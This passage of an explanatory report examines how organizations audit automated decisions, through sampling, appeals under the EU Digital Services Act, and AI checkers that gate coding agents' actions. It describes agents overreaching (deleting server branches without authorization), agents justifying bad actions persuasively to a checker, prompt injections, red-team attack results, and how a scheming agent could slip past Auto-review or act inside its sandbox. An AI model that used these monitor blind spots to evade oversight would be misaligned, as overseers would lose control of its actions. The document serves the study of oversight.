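0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 1.05% = 2.0%

Both samples give a margin of about 0.6 points. Here the marketplace gets five times as many errors to learn from without losing precision. If it drew 1,900 cases from new sellers and only 100 from everyone else, it would find about 380 errors, but the margin would grow to about 1.9 points. Giving a group no chance of selection would be worse, because the sample would never include that group's errors.

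The gain depends on how well the organization can predict where errors are. One possible signal is how users react, and *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using AI models to find unknown kinds of misbehavior this way. If conversations with dissatisfied users were twice as likely as average to contain a violation, reviewers who concentrated on them would find about twice as many violations per hour. That would help with common failures, but a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations would still occur in only two in a million of the conversations reviewed. Appeals can also point to errors, but people choose whether to appeal, so nobody knows the right weights for that sample.

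### Searching for rare cases

Finding very rare failures takes a much stronger signal. OpenAI's LASER method (Logistic Augmented Sampling over Embeddings, Recursively) combines logistic classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts getting similar numbers. A logistic classifier is a simple statistical model that turns those numbers into a probability, and it uses little enough compute to run on huge collections. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, so judging a text with one takes more time and compute.

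"Recursively" suggests a search in rounds. The reasoning model would judge a batch of conversations, the classifier would learn from those verdicts to find similar ones, and its scores would determine the next batch. Suppose 1,000 of a billion conversations are bad, and the million conversations the classifier scores highest include half of them. The reasoning model would then find one bad conversation in every 2,000 it read from that million, instead of one in a million in a random sample.

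Searching only conversations that look suspicious does not reveal the overall error rate, and a classifier trained on known failures may miss unfamiliar ones. Checking an ordinary random sample as well would provide an estimate of that rate and at least a small chance of finding unfamiliar failures.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a technique that deliberately makes a rare outcome more common and then corrects the estimate for the change. If testers make a particular harmful output a hundred times as likely as usual, they count each occurrence as a hundredth of a case. The method estimates how often a model would produce harmful outputs, but it doesn't find harmful decisions the model has already made.

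### Correcting machine verdicts with human ones

An AI checker can examine all million takedowns, but its error count will be off if it makes mistakes. People are more reliable when they have enough time, but they can review only a few thousand. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two. People review a random sample that the checker has also judged, and the difference between their verdicts corrects the checker's overall count. The estimate is

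(average of f over N cases) − (average of f − Y over n cases)

where f is the checker's verdict (1 for wrong, 0 for right), Y is the human verdict, N is the large number of cases that only the checker judged, and n is the small number that people judged too.

Suppose the marketplace's checker, with its miss rate of 10% and false-alarm rate of 1%, examines every takedown. It catches 18,000 of the 20,000 wrong ones and wrongly flags 9,800 correct ones, which gives an estimated error rate of 2.78%. People then review another 2,000 takedowns and find 40 wrong. The checker flagged 56 takedowns in that sample, including 36 of the 40 wrong ones and 20 correct ones. Its count was 16 too high, or 0.80 percentage points of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 2.78% − 0.80% = 1.98%.

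Without the human sample, the marketplace would have reported 2.78% with a margin of only 0.03 points, a very precise wrong answer. The margin of the corrected estimate is

1.96 × √(variance of (f − Y) ÷ n + variance of f ÷ N)

The second term is close to zero when N is a million, and the first is small if the checker usually agrees with people. In this example the margin is 0.48 points, compared with 0.61 for the 2,000 human reviews alone.

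A slightly worse checker would make the estimate less precise than ignoring it. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, the margin is 0.64 points. When few decisions are wrong, even a small false-alarm rate produces a lot of disagreement with the reviewers. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by giving the machine verdicts an adjustable weight, λ:

share people found wrong + λ × (share flagged among N cases − share flagged among n cases)

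If λ is 1, this is the original method, and if λ is 0, it ignores the checker. The data determine the best value, so a useless checker gets a weight near zero and the result is essentially never worse than human review alone. For the marketplace, the margins in percentage points would be:

| Checker's false-alarm rate | 2,000 human reviews alone | With the checker, λ = 1 | With the checker, best λ |
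|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 2% | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

Without the checker, people would have to review about 4,700 cases instead of 2,000 to get a margin of 0.40 points. The method assumes nothing about how the checker works, but the human sample must be random, the reviewers must be right, and the checker must not have trained on the same cases. The method also cannot correct for errors too rare to appear in the human sample. If a billion decisions included ten disasters and the checker missed them all, 2,000 human reviews would almost certainly miss them too, and the estimate would not reflect them.

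## Relying on complaints and appeals

A random sample leaves most wrong decisions in place, so an organization can instead let the people affected find the errors. They know the facts of their own case and have a reason to object when a decision harms them.

Political scientists call this "fire alarm" oversight. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) introduced the term to describe one way the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's actions for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine the agency's decisions, object to them and seek a remedy. The paper argues that Congress preferred fire alarms because other people then do much of the searching, and Congress spends its time on violations that somebody cares about.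 On this account, critics who saw few patrols were wrong to conclude that Congress neglected oversight.

The amount of human work then depends on the number of disputes:

people needed = decisions × share contested × time per complaint ÷ working hours per person

Suppose that each month 30% of the marketplace's 20,000 sellers whose listings were wrongly taken down complain, along with 0.5% of the 980,000 whose listings broke the rules. About 11 full-time people could handle these 10,900 complaints at ten minutes each, while reviewing all million takedowns at that pace would take 1,000 people. If takedowns double and sellers complain at the same rate, the work also doubles, but reviewers would still handle only about 1% of takedowns. The work shrinks if the software makes fewer mistakes. The other 14,000 wrong takedowns stand because those sellers never complained.

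### How the EU's system works

The Digital Services Act applies this approach to social networks, marketplaces and other online platforms. When a platform removes a post, makes it harder to find or suspends an account, it must send the user a statement of reasons. The statement must cover the restriction, the facts and the legal or contractual grounds for it, whether software found the content or made the decision, and how the user can contest it (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025, *Trading nuance for scale?*).

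The platform also files an anonymized copy in the European Commission's public database of 3.8 billion recent statements, 43% of them labeled fully automated. The copies describe each decision but omit the post, so outsiders can count the decisions but can't check whether any was right. Papaevangelou and Votta point out that platforms don't have to record the post's language either. Researchers therefore can't use the database to find out whether Finnish speakers lose more posts than French speakers.

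A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the platform. Under the rule reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them "solely on the basis of automated means." Software can make the original decision alone, because the law requires human involvement only after someone objects. The law sets no minimum time for the review, so a platform could still rely on quick sign-offs like those at Cigna.

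Users have contested 165 million decisions this way in two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). At ten minutes per complaint, reviewing them all would take about 6,900 full-time people across all platforms. YouTube and TikTok alone have together reported nearly 10,000 moderators, so real human review of every complaint looks affordable.

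The user can also go to an independent dispute body without first complaining to the platform, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, counts nine certified bodies in eight countries. The platform pays for the procedure, and the user pays nothing or, in Hungary, a nominal fee. The body's decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage with it in good faith.

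Few cases reach an outside appeals body. Appeals Centre Europe, which handles disputes about six social media platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Of these, 12,400 were within its scope and complete enough to process, including about 7,500 from people who wanted their own content or account back. Five of the six platforms filed about 627 million statements of reasons for restrictions in the second half of 2025. If that half-year was typical, the center received about six eligible requests to restore a person's own content or account for every million restrictions.

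The Digital Services Act also requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, whether or not anyone complains. These platforms must publish the auditors' report within three months of receiving it, along with their risk assessment and their response to the recommendations, as the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* explains. Auditors can find failures that complaints would not reveal. For example, X's *Audit implementation report* responds to a recommendation about how X informs users of the dispute bodies, and users who don't know about those bodies are unlikely to complain that they weren't told.

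### Records that don't match

Judging how well complaints work requires knowing how many decisions there were to complain about. In May 2026, Trujillo and colleagues compared the 630 million statements from eight social media platforms with the platforms' own transparency reports for late 2025, which should describe the same decisions.

Platforms report how many actions they took on their own initiative to enforce their terms, and they also file statements about these actions in a database. The two counts differed by less than 10% for Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest and YouTube's advertising. But LinkedIn reported 4.01 million actions and filed statements for 0.15 million, Snapchat reported 19.79 million and filed statements for 0.69 million, and X reported 20.87 million and filed no statements. TikTok's report listed about 90 million more actions than the database did.

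Filings sometimes exceed the totals in platforms' reports. Snapchat filed 1.76 million statements about actions that followed a notice of illegal content, but its report listed 2,961 such actions. Platforms must also file "without undue delay," yet the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

These gaps make rates unreliable. For a given number of contested LinkedIn decisions, the contested share would be about 22 times higher using the database's total than using the report's. The gaps don't prove that platforms failed to inform their users, because sending a user the statement and filing the public copy are separate steps. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that platforms produce the two records through partly independent workflows.

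### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. According to the European Commission, they overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This doesn't mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong. People mostly contest decisions they believe are wrong, so errors are much more common among disputes than among decisions in general. If reviewers always judge disputes correctly,

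overturn rate = e × a ÷ (e × a + (1 − e) × b)

where e is the error rate, a is the share of wrongly treated people who complain, and b is the share of correctly treated people who complain. An overturn rate of 52% fits an error rate of 2% if wrongly treated people are 53 times as likely to complain as everyone else. It also fits an error rate of 52% if both groups complain equally often.

At the marketplace, the overturn rate changes with the behavior of sellers whose listings did break the rules, even though 2% of takedowns are wrong in every case:

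| Correctly treated sellers who complain | Complaints a month | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,980 | 86% |
| 0.5% | 10,900 | 55% |
| 2% | 25,600 | 23% |

The share of disputed decisions that are overturned can be very different from the share of all decisions that are wrong. TikTok reports that 2.4% of its moderation software's flags are wrong, but Appeals Centre Europe overturned 41 of the 83 TikTok removals it reviewed, or 49%. Both figures could be correct, because TikTok makes hundreds of millions of decisions a year and those 83 disputes are not a random sample of them.

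The overturn rate also depends on who complains. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 63% of the decisions it reviewed in which a platform had left content up. The rate was 84% for disputes from digiQ, a Slovak association that collects hate speech in Slovak, and only 35% for account suspensions, though that last figure is based on fewer than 150 decisions.

Missing evidence distorts the overturn rate further. Appeals Centre Europe decided 7,378 of its 10,285 cases (72%) for the user by default because the platform never supplied the content. It overturned 59% of the 2,907 platform decisions it could review. Including the defaults would raise the rate to 88% without adding any evidence that the platforms were wrong. The reviewed cases may not be typical of disputes either, since platforms may find it easier to supply the content in some kinds of cases than in others.

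Platforms also correct some errors before a dispute body rules. At User Rights, a German body, platforms conceded before a ruling in 35.8% of completed cases, Eder and colleagues report. If those were the plainest mistakes, the rate of rulings against platforms in the remaining cases understates how often complainants were right. User Rights still found against the platform in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed on their legal merits. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and dispute bodies have some interest in showing that users need them. Platforms pay Appeals Centre Europe a fee for each case, according to RTÉ, Ireland's public broadcaster.

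Successful complaints give a minimum number of errors, as long as the reviewers were right to reverse the decisions. By this measure, platforms made at least 50 million mistakes in two years. At the current filing rate, they would have made about 15 billion decisions in that time, so the error rate would be at least 0.3%. Finding out how much higher it is would require reviewing a random sample of the decisions that nobody contested.

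### Denied health claims in the United States

American patients can appeal when an insurer refuses to pay, but they rarely do. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organization KFF, covers insurers that sell plans through HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. In 2024 these insurers denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks, or 19% of the total. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these denials (0.3%), and insurers upheld 66% of those appealed. Patients then took at least 5,881 cases to an independent reviewer, about one for every 14,500 denials.

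Some of the other 99.7% of denials were justified or were later corrected. Of the reasons insurers gave, 25% were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information, and only 5% concerned medical necessity. A doctor's office can often correct the paperwork and submit a new claim, and the original still counts as denied even if the insurer pays the new one.

Most of these denials aren't known to be AI decisions. KFF describes insurers' automated systems as "largely unknown to the public," and the figures don't separate denials by software from denials by people. They show how patients use appeals against denials of either kind.

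Appeals are more common in prior authorization, when the patient is waiting for approval. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits, fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 380,000. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million. If even one in ten of those was wrong, appeals corrected only about half of the errors.

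KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the latest figures, for non-urgent requests to the largest insurers in 2025. Insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (private plans for people with low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace. The Medicare Advantage rate can't be compared directly with the previous year's higher rate, because KFF used a different set of insurers and requests.

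A high overturn rate can mean that the insurer denied too much, or that the doctor sent the necessary records only with the appeal. It can also mean that the insurer reviews appeals carefully, even if its original decisions are no worse than other insurers'. In Medicare Advantage, any denial the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that this gives insurers a reason to look closely at the first appeal, which may help explain why they reverse more denials than in the other two markets. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so a rate of 90% could be based on ten cases or ten thousand.

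### When people can't or don't complain

People can't contest a decision they don't know about. When a platform shows someone's posts to fewer readers, that person may think the posts themselves are the reason, and a job seeker never learns that software didn't show them a job advertisement. The statement of reasons deals with this problem for online platforms, but people often get no notice of other automated decisions. Even people who know about a decision may not know their rights. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure.

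Contesting a decision also has to be worth the trouble. Roughly, a person will appeal if

chance of winning × value of winning > cost of appealing

where the cost includes time, paperwork and stress as well as money. Small losses fail this test even when the complaint is certain to succeed, so an organization can make a very large number of small errors and hear about few of them. The Cigna patient who fought for months over a blood test was an exception. The organization that made the decision often controls the cost of appealing too. If it adds a form or asks for another document, it will receive fewer complaints, and its decisions will seem to have improved.

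KFF notes that new AI tools can help patients and doctors write appeals, which should bring more errors to light. The tools will also make weak complaints easier to file, and the number of disputes can rise much faster than the number of decisions. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had begun to accept new kinds of cases. If reviewers don't have enough time for the complaints they receive, their reviews can become a formality, as any other human review can.

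For some people, a successful appeal comes too late. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision, and a post about an election is worth little after the vote. Winning may also change nothing. According to Eder and colleagues, people who brought cases to User Rights got what they wanted in 69% of disputes with TikTok, but in fewer than 7% of those with Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram.

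Wrong approvals are the largest gap, because the person who receives one has no reason to object. The Digital Services Act narrows this gap by letting people who reported a post contest the platform's decision to leave it up. These cases made up 39% of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe. Many came from organizations like digiQ that search for harmful posts, much as McCubbins and Schwartz expected interest groups to do. After a Champions League match in March 2026, the nonprofit Vigilia Tech submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram. The center had reviewed 20 of them by the time of its report and agreed with Vigilia Tech in all 20.

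But these groups can report only what they can see, in the languages and subjects they have chosen to watch. Nobody outside an insurer sees the fraudulent claims it pays, and if a company's access rules let an intruder into its cloud account, the intruder won't report the mistake.

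## AI systems that check each decision

Finding wrong approvals requires a check that doesn't depend on complaints. An AI checker can examine every decision before it takes effect, but it makes mistakes, and a second AI checker often makes the same mistakes. Some of the best evidence on how often AI checkers are wrong comes from coding agents, because Anthropic and OpenAI both run AI checkers on their agents' actions and publish error rates.

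### One action in Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, includes an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches." A branch is a separate line of work in a code project, stored on the user's computer, a shared server or both. Claude Code listed the branches on the server, selected some by name and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the ones on their computer.

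In auto mode, Claude Code first checks each action against an allow-list. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run immediately, and so does anything the user has specifically permitted. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check, because the user can undo them with version control. Auto mode ignores permissions broad enough to let the agent run any code, since the most dangerous commands would otherwise skip the checker. A command to delete branches on a server is not on the allow-list, so it goes to the checker.

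The checker starts with a fast filter, an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's actions and gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions are to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately.

If the filter flags the command, the same model reads the same material again, this time reasoning step by step before answering. It works out what the command would do, even if the agent has wrapped it inside a script. It then compares the command with more than twenty blocking rules and a few exceptions, and checks whether the user authorized it. For example, a vague request to clean up does not authorize an irreversible mass deletion, so the model blocks the deletion command.

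The agent receives the refusal, the reason for it, and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. It might delete only the local branches, or ask the user which ones to remove. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user how to proceed. If it is running unattended, it ends the session.

Auto mode is now the default for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to *permission modes*, a page in Anthropic's current documentation. If Anthropic's server doesn't return a verdict on an action, Claude Code blocks the action.

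### Why the checker doesn't read the agent's explanations

Before the checker reads a session, auto mode removes everything the agent wrote to the user. An agent can justify a bad action persuasively, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier, and a checker that reads the justification may accept it. The people who checked Magentic-UI's answers had a similar weakness.

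Auto mode also hides the results of the agent's tools, such as the contents of files and web pages, from the checker. These can contain a prompt injection, which is text that an outsider has planted to redirect the agent. The agent has to read this material to do its job, but an injection can't mislead a checker that never sees it. A separate program scans the material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it finds what looks like an injection.

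The checker loses some useful information this way. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the checker miss more real cases of overreach. Showing it only the actions, without the user's messages, gave the lowest miss rate, but the checker then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

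Checking is harder when one agent gives a task to another, because the instruction looks like a user's request to anything that checks the second agent. Auto mode therefore also checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the real user's messages are still available for comparison.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
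|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning pass reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can lift a block but not add one. It lifts most of the mistaken blocks, but also some correct ones.

The 17% is about nine misses out of 52 cases, so the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test excluded harmful actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

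In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. The user might have approved something similar earlier, or given a general instruction that didn't cover such a drastic step. The company tried rewording the checker's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a large improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably worse for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. In Anthropic's later experiment, however, most testers did not review carefully, and the checker missed far fewer dangerous commands than they did.

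Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the checker by inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the checker, mostly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. On a new set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened checker caught about half of those the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses.

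Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without a checker, so the checker had almost nothing to catch. The scenarios were also fixed and tuned against an older Claude model, so an attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better.

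An independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* from April 2026, produced a much worse result. It used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. The system missed 81% of the harmful actions across 128 scenarios, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. This is weak evidence of the miss rate in ordinary work, because the checker is weakest when permission is ambiguous. But some of the misses happened because the agent made risky changes by editing files in the project folder, and those edits were never sent to the checker. A miss rate that covers only the actions a checker sees can therefore be much lower than the miss rate of the whole system.

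### OpenAI's Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar checker for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By default, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands but can't use the network. It has to ask for approval to do anything outside the sandbox. In Auto-review mode, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user.

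The reviewing agent is separate from the main agent because training pushes the main agent to finish its task, and it may come to treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewing agent only has to decide whether the proposed action should run.

In a snapshot of internal use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found a safer approach in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

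Both companies let most actions run without an AI check. OpenAI relies on the sandbox to limit the damage an unchecked action can do. Auto mode skips the check for safe kinds of action, such as a search or an edit that the user can undo. Claude Code's users can also add a sandbox.

Auto-review caught 90.3% of artificial overreach cases and missed 9.7%. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections in three categories of attack, but 90.2% across all categories. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block. These figures are not directly comparable with auto mode's 17% miss rate, which came from real cases. Auto mode did better on artificial cases than on real ones, though the two sets tested different kinds of harm.

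Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. If all those approvals were right, its false-alarm rate was 0.9%. But people approve almost everything, so some of its refusals may have been correct.

The Trajectory Labs test also included Auto-review. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no checker and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, a reduction of about 70%. This is a better measure of a checker's effect than the test of Claude, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed often enough without a checker for one to make a difference. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon afterward, which could change the result.

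OpenAI's own testers also found ways to mislead Auto-review. Trębacz and colleagues do not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees, and they say it does not protect against scheming, in which an AI system strategically hides what it is trying to do. A scheming agent could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check actions.

### Why OpenAI's code reviewer stays quiet

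OpenAI also has an AI checker for finished work. It comments on any faults it finds in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a shared body of code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the checker reviews every pull request inside OpenAI. By October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside users.

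The reviewer could list every possible fault, but many would be false alarms, and developers who keep getting false alarms stop reading the comments. OpenAI therefore accepted that it would find somewhat fewer faults in exchange for being right more often. A comment is worth making only if

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0

where P is the chance that the comment is correct, S is the cost it saves if it is, V is the cost of a person checking it, and F is the extra harm of a false alarm. Rearranged, P has to be greater than (V + F) ÷ (S + F).

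Suppose a real bug would take an hour to fix later, checking the reviewer's comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another twenty. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 37.5% sure. For a bug that would take ten hours to fix, 5% is enough. The reviewer should never mention a spelling mistake that would take two minutes to fix, even if it is certain, because checking the comment takes longer than that.

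The right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms depends on who handles the false alarms. Auto mode's fast filter flags 8.5% of harmless actions, which is acceptable because a slower AI pass reviews them. If that pass also flags a harmless action, the agent usually has to retry only once. When OpenAI trains models to write code, it uses automatic checks designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, since no person has to read the false alarms.

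Authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is evidence that many comments are useful, but it doesn't measure how many are correct, because an author may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. The figure also doesn't count faults that the reviewer never mentioned. Judging the comments is hard even for experts. In a talk with the same title as the article, Trębacz described dismissing comments as wrong and realizing only after an hour's work that the reviewer was right.

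Checking code can take much less computation than writing it. Writing a correct change often means searching through many possibilities, while showing that a change is faulty may take only one well-chosen test. In an OpenAI evaluation, an AI reviewer caught a large share of the serious faults that people had already confirmed, using a small fraction of the computation used to write the code. When OpenAI gave the reviewer less computation, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The evaluation could not measure how many faults both the reviewer and the people had missed.

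### A billion actions with few harmful ones

Suppose agents take a billion actions and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 100,000 harmful actions and 999.9 million harmless ones. If every action went through a checker with auto mode's first published error rates, the results would be:

- 17,000 harmful actions get through (17% of 100,000)
- 83,000 harmful actions are real catches
- about 4 million harmless actions trigger false alarms (0.4% of 999.9 million)

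Only 83,000 of about 4.08 million alarms are real, or 2%. The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = b × (1 − m) ÷ (b × (1 − m) + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false-alarm rate. The one-in-10,000 base rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Harmful actions | Misses per billion actions | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
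|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,700,000 | 4.0 million | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 170,000 | 4.0 million | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 17,000 | 4.0 million | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 170 | 4.0 million | 0.02% |

The number of false alarms barely changes, because almost all actions are harmless in every row. When the agent is safer, a smaller share of the checker's alarms are therefore real, even though the checker is no worse. If one in 10,000 actions is harmful, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 0.4% to about 0.008% for half of the alarms to be real.

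If an organization sent every alarm to a person, that person would have to review 48 false alarms for each real one and would probably learn to approve without reading. Auto mode avoids this by returning refusals to the agent.

By the same arithmetic, the fast filter alone would miss 6,600 harmful actions and raise 85 million false alarms. Adding the reasoning pass removes about 81 million of those false alarms but lets through another 10,400 harmful actions, or one for every 7,800 false alarms removed. If each false alarm takes up 30 seconds of the agent's time, the reasoning pass saves about 65 hours of agent time for each additional harmful action it lets through. This is a good trade if the typical harm is an hour of lost work, but a poor one if it is a deleted customer database.

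But the filter alone would hardly be usable. With an 8.5% false-alarm rate, a session would reach the limit of 20 refusals after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at a 0.4% rate.

### Two checkers that make the same mistakes

Adding a second checker seems an obvious way to catch the 17,000 misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two checkers miss the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula:

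share missed by both = m₁ × m₂ + ρ × √(m₁ × (1 − m₁) × m₂ × (1 − m₂))

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two checkers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means the misses are independent. If the checkers have the same miss rate, a correlation of 1 means they always miss the same cases.

If each checker misses 17% and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.17 × 0.17, or 2.9%. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.5 × 0.17 × 0.83, or 7.1%, for a total of about 10%.

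| Correlation between misses | Missed by both | Misses among 100,000 harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2,900 |
| 0.25 | 6.4% | 6,400 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 9,900 |
| 1 | 17% | 17,000 |

If the two checkers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second checker catches about 7,000 of the first one's misses, half as many as an independent checker would. The second checker also adds false alarms if either checker can block an action. With the same correlation between their false alarms, the false alarm rate would rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, or another 2 million per billion actions.

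### How often models make the same errors

Language models' errors overlap far more than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another set, with more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

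More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with another measure of similarity. Better models should make better checkers, but if this trend continues, other models will share more and more of their remaining errors.

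Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. A large model from the Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from a Llama model. The Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, getting 51% right while the smaller Qwen model got 41%. Across nine judges, the bias remained after the researchers accounted for accuracy, and judges also favored similar models from outside their own family.

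Larger panels soon stop helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converted this into a number of independent votes:

independent votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

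where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation. For nine judges this comes to about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be worth no more than 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best single member was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on 9.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

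Many of these items are ambiguous, and the majority of 100 people isn't always right. But the panel was also worth only two votes on a separate test with clearer answers. Kohli estimates that human panels are worth four to six votes. That estimate comes from drawing answers at random from the pooled human responses, which may make people look more independent than a real group of reviewers.

The average correlation between pairs of models can also understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, while a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Neither voting among these models nor choosing the best one for each problem could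 have solved those 17. To know how often all its checkers fail at once, an organization has to measure that rate directly.

### Different models and different information

Using checkers from different companies is the usual remedy, but the evidence that it works is weak. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge the same claims as true or false, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They took each verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

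With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the two models came from different companies. Kohli likewise found that the two judges in each of the three most correlated pairs came from different companies.

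The formula shows why diversity achieves little on its own. If two checkers each miss 17% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 9.9%. Halving the correlation lowers this to 6.4%, while halving both miss rates lowers it to 4.6%. Replacing one of two accurate checkers from the same company with a less accurate one from another company can even make the pair miss more.

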